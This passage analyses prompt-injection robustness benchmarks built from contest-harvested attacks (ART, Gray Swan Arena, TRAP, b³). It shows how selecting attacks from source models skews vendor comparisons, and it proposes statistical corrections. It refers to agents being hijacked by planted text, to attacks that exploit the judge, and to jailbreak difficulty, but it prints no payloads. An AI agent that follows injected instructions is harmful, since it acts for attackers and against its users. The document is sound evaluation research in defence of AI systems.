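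In ART, attacks recorded against OpenAI's o3 were among those that transferred best to other models. The organisers added o3 late in the competition, when participants already had weeks of proven attacks to try on it, and they warn that the late addition may have inflated its attack success rate. If many of these attacks had first worked on other models, that would explain their high transfer rate without any special quality in o3's weaknesses.

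Some attacks may transfer because they exploit the judge. ART's organisers found attacks that counted as successes under the literal wording of a rule but not its intent. One participant got credit for making an agent break its instruction not to write in French by having it repeat a French word borrowed from English. Almost any model would repeat the word, so the attack would appear to transfer widely. The stricter judge probably removed many such cases from the benchmark, though the organisers don't report how many remained.

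Every attack in the Arena replay ran only once on each target, so individual cells are noisy, especially in the Opus row. TRAP's full results also come from a single run. When Korgul and colleagues ran a sample of 120 tasks three times, the overall attack success rate varied by less than three percentage points. But different attacks could have succeeded each time without changing the overall rate much, and the TRAP matrix has no diagonal that would show whether they did.

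### Harvesting from strong and weak models

Attacks harvested from a weak model are a poor test of strong ones. Of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL in the Arena, 0% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Those scores would barely help a buyer choose between the two Claude models, yet in the live competition, where people targeted each model directly, attacks succeeded about twice as often on Sonnet as on Opus. The near-zero scores show only that both models resist attacks fitted to Qwen3 VL, not prompt injection in general.

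A set harvested from the most robust model may be hard for every model, but it will be small. In the live competition, only about 60 attempts on Opus succeeded, compared with about 1,700 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set is also the most unfair to its source, because the most robust model has the largest advantage that a comparison based on its own failures can hide.

If TRAP's attack set included only the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5, that model would have an attack success rate of 100% and look the most vulnerable of the six, although it was the most robust over the full pool of 630. The rates for the other five would rise from between 17% and 43% to between 74% and 90%. The set would also distort how those five compare with each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have a rate of 90.0% and DeepSeek-R1 88.8%, although DeepSeek-R1 was more than twice as vulnerable over the full pool. Most of the attacks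 that separate those two models failed on GPT-5, so they would not be in the set.

Even a shared pool like TRAP's favours some models over others. Korgul and colleagues slightly reworded the injections in one food-delivery task to refer to the user's request. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from zero to 11 out of 35, while those on DeepSeek-R1 fell from eight to seven. Gemini thus replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the most vulnerable of the six models on that task.

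## How harvested attack sets distort comparisons between vendors

The best-known comparisons between vendors use a *pooled set*, which combines attacks harvested from several source models. Each source model still biases the scores, in proportion to the share of attacks that came from it.

### How pooling spreads the bias

Let $w_s$ be the share of the pooled set that came from source model $s$, and let $T_{sm}$ be the transfer rate from $s$ to model $m$. Model $m$'s score on the whole set is then

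$$\text{score}_m = \sum_s w_s\,T_{sm}$$

If $m$ was itself a source, one term in this sum is its own share multiplied by its rerun rate. Let $R_m$ be the attack success rate on $m$ of everyone else's attacks. The effect of its own attacks on its score is

$$\text{score}_m - R_m = w_m\,(T_{mm} - R_m)$$

Changing the share of attacks harvested from each model can reverse their ranking. In the second of the hand-counted cases, 5% of attacks break A and 8% break B, 40% of A's attacks work on B, and 25% of B's work on A. If half the set comes from each model, the attack success rate is 62.5% on A and 70% on B, which correctly ranks A as more robust. If 60% of the set comes from A, the rates are 70% on A and 64% on B, so B wrongly appears more robust.

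Keeping every success from both models would rank them correctly here. The set would then have 50 attacks from A and 80 from B, and the scores would be 54% and 77%. With two models, this works whenever both faced the same attacks and each attack either always or never works on a given model. Competitions meet neither condition, and their organisers usually limit how many attacks each model supplies, which also changes each model's share of the set.

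The Arena benchmark allows at most nine attacks per model and scenario. The table takes the counts that Dziemian and colleagues give for each source model and groups them by developer.

| Developer | Attacks from each model | Total | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova 1 Premier 315, Nova 2 Lite 272 | 587 | 21.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 344 | 344 | 12.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 150, Haiku 4.5 143, Opus 4.5 44 | 337 | 12.6% |
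| Alibaba | Qwen3 VL 276 | 276 | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 163, GPT-5.1 109 | 272 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 253 | 253 | 9.4% |
| Meta | SecAlign 70B 217 | 217 | 8.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking 211 | 211 | 7.9% |
| xAI | Grok 4 182 | 182 | 6.8% |

Without the limit, attacks on the weaker models would have made up even more of the benchmark. In the live competition, about 28 times as many attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, but the benchmark includes only eight times as many. The limit roughly doubled the share of attacks that came from Opus, from about 0.7% of all successful attacks to 1.6% of the benchmark.

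That 1.6% has a large effect on Opus's score. As the last section showed, at least 22 of the roughly 67 attacks that worked on Opus were harvested from Opus itself, so its score falls from 2.5% to at most 1.7% on attacks harvested from other models. If all 44 attacks harvested from Opus had worked on it again, it would score 0.9% on the rest. The attacks harvested from Opus therefore account for between a third and two thirds of its failures.

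Gemini's own attacks raise its score by more percentage points than Opus's own attacks raise Opus's score, but by a smaller proportion. If Gemini's rerun rate was 60%, removing its own attacks would lower its score from 45% to about 43%. Gemini looks 18 times as vulnerable as Opus on the full set. It looks about 25 times as vulnerable if we leave each model's own attacks out of its score and assume rerun rates of 60% for Gemini and 50% for Opus.

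Small differences like these grow when developers report the chance that at least one of several attacks works. If each of 15 attacks independently has a 2.5% chance of working, at least one succeeds 32% of the time. With a 1.7% chance, the figure is 23%, so a gap of 0.8 points for a single attack becomes nine points for 15.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places

In the live competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of any model, at 8.5%. On the pooled set it scored 45%, while Qwen3 VL scored 53% and Nova 1 Premier 51%. Gemini therefore ranks as the most vulnerable of the three in the live results but the least vulnerable on the pooled set. With 2,679 attacks in the pooled set, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point if the attacks are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's lower score there.

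The attacks harvested by breaking Gemini don't explain the change either. The set contains more of them than attacks harvested from any other model, which should have made Gemini look worse.

Part of the explanation may be the mix of scenarios. When Gemini operated a computer through screenshots, 16.2% of live attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% in tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini would still rank as the most vulnerable without the computer-use results, but by much less. The benchmark gives little weight to computer use, Gemini's worst area. Eight of the 41 scenarios involve it, but they supply only 230 of the benchmark's attacks, or 8.6%.

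Nova 1 Premier may also have scored worse because some attacks came from another model by the same vendor. It was tested on 272 attacks harvested from Nova 2 Lite, in addition to the 315 harvested from Nova 1 Premier itself. If the two models share weaknesses, as models from one vendor did in the earlier ART contest, those 272 attacks would work unusually well on Nova 1 Premier. Neither Gemini nor Qwen3 VL had another model from its vendor among the sources, so this can't explain why Qwen also overtook Gemini.

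The two tests also measure different things. The live rate reflects how often people succeeded when working on Gemini directly, whereas 87% of the attacks Gemini faced on the benchmark were developed against other models. Gemini may be unusually vulnerable to attacks tailored to it, while Qwen is more vulnerable to attacks tailored to other models. The live result is probably more relevant to a company worried about an attacker who studies its agent. The pooled score is closer to the risk from text planted on a public web page for any agent to read.

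### Models added after the harvest

A model added after the harvest has no attacks in the set that were harvested by breaking it, so its score lacks the term that usually hurts a source model most. On ART, this was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. ART included at most five attacks per model and scenario, so no source model supplied more than 220 of its 4,700 attacks. By the formula above, a model's own attacks could raise its single-attack success rate by at most 4.7 percentage points.

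*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cites the two models as evidence that the attacks work on systems they weren't originally aimed at. That conclusion holds because the missing attacks would only have made the two models look worse. Ranking them against the others is harder, because attackers could break nearly every model in nearly every scenario after ten attempts. The models differ much only on a single attempt, where attacks succeeded in about 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model.

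On the Arena set, the models added late were Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning version of Kimi K2. Gemini 3 Pro had an attack success rate of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement could come from the 344 attacks harvested from the older model, but not all of it. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates on the other 2,335 attacks would be about 37% and 18%. Google's newer model is therefore clearly better at resisting attacks found on other companies' models.

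Like the replayed email attacks, the benchmark tests Gemini 3 Pro only on weaknesses it shares with at least one earlier model, so it can't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have done in the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that reasoning made Kimi K2 more robust. The reasoning version did better, scoring 30% to the late-added version's 35%, even though it supplied 211 attacks and the late-added version supplied none. The selection of attacks counted against the reasoning version, so it probably hid part of the benefit of reasoning.

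### Uneven effort

A model's share of the set depends on both how often people attacked it and how robust it is. Participants made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 was available only in the second of the two main waves, so it was not attacked in the earlier scenarios and received the fewest attempts of any model. Technical problems made Meta's SecAlign unavailable for part of the competition.

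A model that joins late can look better or worse depending on which result a buyer reads. Attacks that already worked on other models can raise its live rate, as may have happened to o3 in ART. But there is also less time to collect attacks against a late model, which lowers its score on the pooled set. This second effect is small for GPT-5.1, because attacks collected against it make up 4.1% of the set, and doubling that share would raise its score by less than four points.

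The concentration of activity among the 50 most active users is harder to correct for. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of the groups a single person had written every attack. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates like these. If the same people had spent that week on other models, the set would contain a different mix of attacks.

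The benchmark also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. If 50 people wrote 88% of its attacks, each wrote about 47 on average. Even a weak tendency for one person's attacks to succeed or fail together, say a correlation of 0.05, would nearly double the standard error of each score. The gap between Gemini and Qwen3 VL would still be hard to attribute to chance, but chance could easily explain a gap of two or three points between other models.

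Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models are nevertheless real, because most models faced a similar number of attackers and the ranking of models by break rate stayed largely stable during the competition. This is good evidence about the live rates, but it doesn't settle whether the differences hold in the pooled set, where the limit of nine attacks and the choice of scenarios also affect the result.

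### Attack data that goes back to developers

Gray Swan gave participating developers attack data covering their own models and open-weight ones, and a developer could train its next model on that data. A comparison of its old and new models would be skewed if the test included attacks tailored to the old model, because the new model would have been trained on those attacks.

If the training teaches the new model to resist that type of attack in general, the lower score reflects a real improvement. The score is misleading only if the model has learned to resist those particular texts and a new attacker would find it just as easy to break. Suppose a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro were identical except that it resisted all 344 attacks harvested from its predecessor. Assuming a 60% rerun rate for the old model, the score would fall from 45% to about 37%.

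A vendor with a robust model could gain proportionally more from receiving the attacks that broke its own models. Of the roughly 67 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, at least 22 were developed against Opus itself. More than 15 others were developed against Claude Sonnet 4.5, since over 10% of Sonnet's 150 attacks worked on Opus. More than half of Opus's failures therefore came from attacks on Claude models, which Anthropic was due to receive. If a successor resisted those attacks but still failed on the rest, its attack success rate would be about 1.1% instead of 2.5%.

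The open-weight models add to what developers can see. Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and SecAlign supplied 957 of the benchmark's attacks. The paper names Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the developers that collaborated on the competition. If each received the data as described, the attacks in its possession would cover this much of the benchmark:

| Developer | Attacks on its own closed models | Attacks on open-weight models | Share of the benchmark |
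|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 587 | 957 | 58% |
| Anthropic | 337 | 957 | 48% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 957 | 46% |
| Meta | 0 | 957 | 36% |

Withholding the benchmark from the public therefore doesn't keep it secret from the companies it ranks. A developer outside the arrangement would have none of this material, another difference between vendors.

Neither the competition papers nor Anthropic's system cards show that any developer improved its score this way. Gemini 3 Pro's large improvement isn't good evidence, because the paper doesn't name Google as a collaborator. The closest thing to evidence is from 2023, when researchers suspected that OpenAI had fixed weaknesses people had already exposed in ChatGPT and GPT-3.5.

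A live contest with new scenarios can help distinguish real robustness from familiarity with old attacks. Gray Swan ran one for a week in 2026 and paid expert attackers for successful attacks on models whose names it hid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that 0.19% of attempts succeeded on Sonnet 5 and 1.41% on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The attackers could adapt to both models, so Sonnet 5's advantage can't simply come from having memorised an older set. The contest can't show whether training on shared attacks contributed to that advantage.

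Anthropic's automated coding test could favour newer models in a similar way, because its attack program practises on a "previous set of models" before attacking the latest ones in the same scenarios. According to Anthropic's Opus 5 card, with thinking on and safeguards off, 7.03% of the program's attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.31% on Sonnet 5, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. In the coding part of the live contest, the rates were 0.41% and 0.1%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Practice on Opus 4.8 could explain why the ratio was larger in the automated test, but so could the different scenarios and attackers, and the card does not identify the practice models.

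### The public subset of 95 attacks

Most researchers can download only the 95 Arena attacks that worked on Qwen and on no closed model. Restricting access to the rest limits the harm from publication, but it makes the downloadable subset useless for comparing Qwen with those closed models.

The selection favours the closed models in two ways. It includes only attacks that succeeded on Qwen, and then removes any that also succeeded on one of the closed models. The recorded attack success rate is therefore necessarily 100% for Qwen and 0% for every closed model. On the full benchmark, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier were only two points apart.

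Running the 95 attacks again would narrow the gap between Qwen and the closed models. Some attacks would fail on Qwen, and a few would probably succeed on closed models that had resisted them once by luck. For example, an attack with a 20% chance of working on Nova 1 Premier has an 80% chance of failing on a single attempt. The comparison would still be unfair, because the filter removed most of the attacks that work reliably on closed models.

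Newer closed models would also have an advantage if they inherited their predecessors' strengths. A low score would then mean little more than that the new model resists the attacks its predecessor resisted. The subset is better suited to checking that a copy of the test environment works, or to comparing Qwen's results with and without a defence.

### What developers' system cards compare

AI developers report tests of a new model in documents called system cards. These bring harvested sets to a much larger audience than competition papers do, often in a single chart showing several vendors.

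When Claude Opus 4.5 launched in November 2025, for example, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's claim that it was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates against it of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for one, ten and 100 attempts. In the chart that Willison described, the rates were 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8% for GPT-5.1.

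These figures come from ART, which Anthropic used as a tool-use benchmark in the Opus 4.5 card. The later Sonnet 5 card explains that attackers refined the attacks against models available during the contest, and that Gray Swan then selected attacks that worked on several models. All three models in the comparison were released after the contest, which took place in spring 2025, so none faced attacks harvested from itself. But the contest included earlier models from all three vendors, and we don't know how far the new models inherited the earlier models' weaknesses or were trained against them.

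For Sonnet 5, Anthropic replaced ART with the set of 1,130 attacks. In its notes on the results, Anthropic warns that the scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are "not directly comparable" because both models were in the competition that supplied the attacks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were not in it, and Anthropic calls their results directly comparable tests of attack transfer.

The warning is correct, but leaving out the source models doesn't make the remaining comparison neutral. Two models outside the harvest can share the sources' weaknesses to different degrees, as the replay of the email attacks showed. Sonnet 5 is the successor of Sonnet 4.6, a source model. It could do worse than its real robustness would suggest if it inherited Sonnet 4.6's weaknesses, or better if Anthropic trained it on similar attacks. The card doesn't list all the models in the competition, so readers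 can't tell whether GPT-5.5 also succeeded a source model.

How the 1,130 attacks were chosen also affects the comparison. Anthropic writes that "we selected" attacks that transferred well across the target models, but it built the benchmark with Gray Swan, UK AISI, CAISI and other developers, so it is unclear who selected them. Requiring attacks to work on many models removes those that exploit one source model's quirks, which reduces the bias against that model. It also removes most attacks that would expose an unusual weakness, which favours any model that fails in unusual ways.

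The Opus 5 card of July 2026 uses the same set. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

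Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards but tested rivals' models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would make the rivals look better, so they can't explain Claude's lead. On the other hand, the card states that Claude never saw the environments in Anthropic's browser test during training, while its description of the Gray Swan set includes no such statement.

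The results over 15 attempts also depend on how a model's weaknesses are spread across scenarios. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20%. Sol's failures must therefore be concentrated in certain scenarios, so replacing a few of the 28 could change its score considerably.

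The live contest supports Sonnet 5's lead over other vendors' models, but Anthropic says it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when that model's card appeared. The evidence for Opus 5's lead therefore came entirely from transferred attacks.

Such qualifications are easily lost when results are quoted. In Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the card's results but left out its account of how the organisers had gathered the attacks and the difference in safeguards. He concluded that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases of prompt injection. The data support that conclusion for the attacks in the set, but they are weaker evidence about new attacks on Opus 5.

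Other vendors give buyers less to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI reported only benchmark scores for injection in its GPT-5.2 documentation, that Google reported only relative improvements for Gemini 3, and that neither gave results for repeated attempts. A company that reports only improvement over its own earlier models can also benefit from source bias if the attacks in its test came from those models.

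Meta's published results measure how well added protection works, not how robust the underlying model is. According to another VentureBeat article, Meta tested two protective programs on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%. Comparing this result with Anthropic's model scores would mean comparing different systems on different attacks.

### The broad order of model families

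Despite these problems, the same families tend to come out ahead. Claude models were the most robust in the ART competition in spring 2025. They were again the most robust in the first Arena competition, both in the live results and on the pooled set, where Grok 4 and the GPT models came next and open-weight and Nova models were generally weaker. The later tests also put Claude first:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
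|---|---|---|---|
| ART attacks, one attempt | Opus 4.5: 4.7% | GPT-5.1: 12.6% | Gemini 3 Pro: 12.5% |
| Newer Gray Swan set, 15 attempts | Sonnet 5: 5.9% | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: higher than Sonnet 5 |
| Live contest, share of attempts | Sonnet 5: 0.19% | GPT-5.5: 3.08% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 6.66% |

In the live contest, attackers could adapt to every model, so the comparison doesn't depend on attacks carried over from elsewhere. Anthropic also led OpenAI and Google there, and Sonnet 4.6, whose score on the fixed set was not comparable, did better than GPT-5.5.

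In the first Arena set, the most direct form of source bias worked against Claude, since 337 of the attacks came from breaking Claude models. Attacks harvested from Opus 4.5 made up 1.6% of the set, and we can estimate how large that share would have to be for Opus to lose its lead over Gemini 3 Pro. These attacks worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time. If they worked on Gemini 3 Pro at that minimum rate and on Opus in 50% of reruns, they would have to make up about 70% of the set before Opus looked worse. If they worked on Opus in 80% of reruns, they would have to make up about 28%.

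The tests behind the ranking that survives are not fully independent of one another. Gray Swan ran all the competitions that produced these results, many of the same people may have taken part, and Anthropic helped to sponsor or organise several of them. If those attackers share a habit, such as preferring tricks that worked on older models, it could favour the same model family every time.

CAISI reports that a separate evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones, which agrees with the gap between stronger and weaker families. The persuasion attacks on web agents described earlier were not fitted to a particular model, and GPT-5 resisted them better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. That Claude model was from an older generation, so the result doesn't contradict the Arena's, but it shows that a family's lead need not extend to every model in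 it.

A buyer can therefore be reasonably confident in a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.5 at 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45%, which appeared in both the live results and the pooled set. The order of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL is much less reliable, because it changed between two tests from the same competition.

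## Ways to reduce or correct the bias

Benchmark builders can reduce source bias by changing how they collect attacks, which attacks they include, or how they calculate scores. Most of these changes address only part of the problem, and some remove the effect of luck but increase the effect of filtering.

### Changing the harvest

The Arena's organisers hid the models' names from participants. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, went further when collecting attacks for their security benchmark, b³. They randomly assigned each of 947 players to one of seven models for the whole game. Any difference in attacker skill between models is then due to chance, which makes live success rates easier to compare. Testers should still compare the rates level by level, because players had to beat one level before moving to a harder one, and those facing a robust model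 probably spent more of their attempts on the easy levels.

Random assignment doesn't remove filtering, because the successful attacks are still those that suit the source model. It can increase the source bias, because a player who sees only one model can't adapt an attack to several.

Organisers can also equalise either the number of attempts on each model or the number of successful attacks collected from each. At the Arena's live success rates, 10,000 attempts would produce about 50 successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 and 850 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Collecting the same number from both would take 17 times as many attempts on Opus as on Gemini, which would give attackers far more time to adapt to Opus. Equal attempts are therefore better for comparing live success rates, and builders can adjust for the unequal numbers of attacks afterwards.

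Rerunning each successful attack before keeping it filters out most of those that succeeded by luck. In an earlier example, 950 attacks each had a 2% chance of working on model A and 50 had a 60% chance. One run of each produces about 49 successes, 19 of them from weak attacks. If the testers run those 49 three more times and keep the ones that succeed at least twice, they will keep about 19 strong attacks and almost certainly no weak ones. This takes only 147 extra runs.

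Keeping only attacks that succeed in repeated runs makes the set more reliable but increases its bias against the source model, A. Suppose 20 of the 50 attacks that are strong against A are also strong against an equally robust model B. A rerun of the original 49 attacks then succeeds about 38% of the time on A and 17% on B. With the stricter set, the rates are 60% and 25%, so the gap rises from 21 to 35 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the original set because it included more weak attacks, most of which rarely worked on either model. The final scores also need new runs, since some of the remaining attacks will have succeeded by chance in the earlier ones.

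Another option is to harvest attacks only from models that won't be part of the comparison. No model is then tested on attacks harvested from it, although the compared models may still share the source's weaknesses to different degrees, as in the replay of the email attacks. The source also has to be robust, because attacks harvested from weak models rarely work on strong ones. But only a few vendors make robust models, and they usually have other models in the comparison.

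### Selecting from the successful attacks

A pooled set can give every source model equal weight, either by including the same number of attacks from each or by calculating a success rate for each source and averaging those rates. This keeps attacks from the weakest models from dominating the result. The bias remains unequal, because attacks harvested from a model still tend to hurt its score most if it is one of the most robust.

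If all 13 source models in the Arena had equal weight, the attacks harvested from Opus would count for 7.7% of the score instead of 1.6%. If half of those attacks worked again on Opus, the most robust model, it would look about twice as vulnerable, with its score rising from 2.5% to about 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would hardly change.

Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with a varied group of models, or weighting each question by which models' filters selected it. They thought this might spread the disadvantage over more models and make the rankings more stable, but would require much more computation. It would not help with questions with doubtful labels, because all their source models tended to select those. In injection testing, attacks that exploit the judge would also remain in the set.

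### The b³ benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Lakera, applied this idea to prompt injection in a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They built ten scenarios, such as a travel planner that reads web pages and an assistant that reviews code. Six involve indirect injection, and in the other four the attacker types directly into the application. Each scenario tests one model response, not a whole task.

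Each scenario in the benchmark has three levels of defence. The first gives the model basic instructions, the second gives it stricter ones and sometimes additional harmless text to read, and the third combines the basic instructions with a judge that uses the same model that is under attack. Ordinary programs scored each player's attempt from 0 to 100, mainly by comparing the response with what the attacker wanted, and an attempt succeeded if it scored above 75. The researchers avoided using language-model judges for scoring because players might have attacked the judge instead.

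The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues selected from the successes as follows:

1. Run every successful attack again on all seven contest models.
2. Average its scores over the models and repetitions.
3. Keep the seven attacks with the highest averages for each level of each scenario. If an attack qualifies for several levels, fill the gap with the next best one.

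This produced 210 attacks, about 0.1% of those the players wrote. The first step needed at least 76,545 runs, while running the whole attempt pool once on all seven models would have needed about 1.36 million. The researchers then tested 34 models, running each scenario's 21 attacks five times at every level.

The selection rule removes most of the luck, because an attack that succeeded once by chance will score poorly when they run it again. It also reduces the effect of filtering. We can see this by adapting the earlier formula to a simpler rule, in which testers keep each attack with a probability proportional to its average chance of success across the seven models. Contest model $m$'s expected score is then

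$$\text{score}_m = \mu_m + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_m) + \sum_{s \neq m}\mathrm{Cov}(p_s, p_m)}{7\bar{\mu}}$$

Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the average success rate over all seven models and all the attacks considered. The variance, which caused most of the source's disadvantage in the original formula, is now only one of seven terms. The other six measure how much the model shares weaknesses with the others. Choosing the top seven attacks is stricter than this rule, but it also favors attacks that work on many models.

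Selecting attacks that work on many models can hide weaknesses that only one model has. An attack that always works on its source model and never on the other six has an average score of 0.14 across all seven. The 210 selected attacks average 0.56, and even the weaker attacks that the researchers released publicly average 0.18. A model could therefore have hundreds of reliable weaknesses of its own without any of them appearing in the benchmark.

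Suppose ten attacks each work 60% of the time on all seven models, and another 100 always work on model D but never on the others. The benchmark keeps only seven of the first ten, so all seven models score 60%. D is far more vulnerable across the whole pool, but the scores don't show it. An attacker with time to study D would find the 100 attacks that work only on D.

### How stable is the b³ ranking?

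Bazinska and colleagues changed the selection in four ways and checked whether the models still ranked in the same order. They tripled the number of attacks, took one attack from each contest model for every level and scenario, left each model's own attacks out of its score, and removed every attack that scored above 0.75 on any model before selecting. They report that most of the ranking stayed the same under all four changes. Leaving out a model's own attacks didn't change the order, which they consider evidence that the benchmark isn't overfitted to the contest models.

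That conclusion is reasonable for the 210 selected attacks, but the test is weak evidence about the 10,935 successes they came from. The selection had already removed most attacks that worked on only one model, so there was little bias left to correct by leaving out each model's own attacks. Leaving them out also doesn't completely undo the selection, because each model's results helped decide which of the other models' attacks to keep. A more informative test would compare the rankings on all 10,935 successes, with and without each model's own attacks.

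Bazinska and colleagues ran two further tests, comparing model rankings with a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. They wrote ten new scenarios and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the attacks to fit them. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the attacks again to fit the old scenarios, and the correlation with the original ranking was 0.57. In this second test, only the attacks differed from the original benchmark. The researchers conclude that the quality of the attacks affects the ranking more than the choice of scenarios does.

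These correlations probably cover only the seven contest models. The researchers say that about 97% of random rankings would have a correlation below 0.75 and about 90% below 0.57, which matches a list of seven models. With 34 models, more than 99.9% would fall below 0.57. If the four selection tests also used seven models, an unchanged order is weaker evidence than it would be for all 34, because seven models with large gaps between them are hard to reorder.

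They also found that models from the contest and models added later had similar average scores. But the two groups differ in other ways. The later group includes newer Claude models that did very well and open-weight models that did badly, so similar averages could hide a bias against the contest models.

The benchmark's published margins of error don't help with this problem, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the repeated runs of each attack while keeping the attacks and scenarios fixed. The margins measure how much a score might change if someone ran the same 210 attacks again, but not how much it might change with a different selection.

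### Leaving out a model's own attacks

Builders can also keep a harvested set as it is and change how they report the results, most simply by publishing success rates separately for each source model. Readers can then see whether a model's poor score comes mainly from attacks developed against it, though the set itself remains biased.

A further step is to score each model without the attacks harvested by breaking it. The table applies this to the earlier invented transfer matrix, with equal numbers of attacks from each source.

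| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks harvested from A | 70% | 30% | 45% |
| Attacks harvested from B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Attacks harvested from C | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Score on all the attacks | 35% | 37% | 50% |
| Score without the model's own attacks | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| True rate over the attempt pool | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A and B look almost equally vulnerable when scored on all the attacks. When each model's score leaves out the attacks harvested from it, B's score is about 1.4 times A's, close to the true ratio of 1.5. This correction requires no extra resources and removes all three parts of the bias that come from a model's own attacks. It doesn't remove the effect of attacks harvested from a closely related model, but testers could reduce that effect by leaving out every attack harvested from the same vendor's models.

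The drawback is that each model is now scored on a different set of attacks. Suppose more skilled people had attacked C, and the attacks harvested from it worked 45% of the time on A and 60% on B. With each model's own attacks excluded, the scores would be about 33% for A, 45% for B and 43% for C. B would wrongly look more vulnerable than C, because only C's score leaves out the strong attacks harvested from C.

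Testers can avoid this bias by comparing two models only on attacks harvested from neither. To compare B and C, they would use A's attacks, which succeed 30% of the time on B and 45% on C and so correctly rank B as more robust. But each comparison then uses fewer attacks, and with many models the rankings can be circular, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Weighting the attacks

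Survey researchers often correct for uneven selection by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be included. The same method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, can be applied to a harvest. If $\pi(a)$ is the chance that attack $a$ entered the set, $N$ is the number of attacks in the attempt pool, and $x_m(a)$ is 1 if the attack works on model $m$ in a new run and 0 if it doesn't, the estimated success rate over the pool is

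$$\hat{\mu}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a\ \text{kept}}\frac{x_m(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

In the example with 950 weak attacks and 50 strong ones, a weak attack gets 30 times the weight of a strong one. On average, this gives the correct rate of 4.9% for both A and B. However, about 19 weak attacks carry 95% of the weight, so B's result depends on whether they include any of the 30 attacks that are weak against A but strong against B. The chance that they include none is 55%, and the estimate for B is then about 3%. If they include one, it is about 6%.

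Testers also have to estimate each attack's chance of being kept. An attack that works 2% of the time will probably fail every time in ten reruns, which would wrongly suggest that it could never have entered the set.

Weighting can't recover attacks that had no chance of working on the source. In the second hand-counted case, 60 attacks break B but never A, so none of them can enter A's harvest. The method correctly estimates A's success rate at 5%, but it puts B's at 2% when the true rate is 8%.

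*Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a related problem with jailbreaks. The researchers modeled how hard it was to get each of 400 prompts past a language model's safeguards, using up to about 10,000 attempts per prompt. Excluding prompts that never succeeded lowered one estimate of Llama's average resistance from 2.75 to 2.05, which made Llama look easier to break than it was.

The organisers can recover the missing attacks if they kept the failures. In the second case, testers could take a random 200 of the 950 attacks that failed on A and run them on B. About 13 would work, and scaling up that result gives an estimated overall success rate on B of about 8%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. For the Arena, running 500 failed attempts from each source model on all 13 models would take 84,500 runs. That is more than twice as many as the kept attacks need, but far fewer than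 the 3.5 million needed for the whole pool. This would correct for filtering but not for adaptation, because the failed attempts were also aimed at their source model.

### Modelling difficulty

*Item response models*, which exam boards use to compare people who answered different questions, estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. A version for harvested attacks could include an extra term for attacks that run on their own source:

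$$\log\frac{p_m(a)}{1-p_m(a)} = v_m + e_a + g\,I_{am}$$

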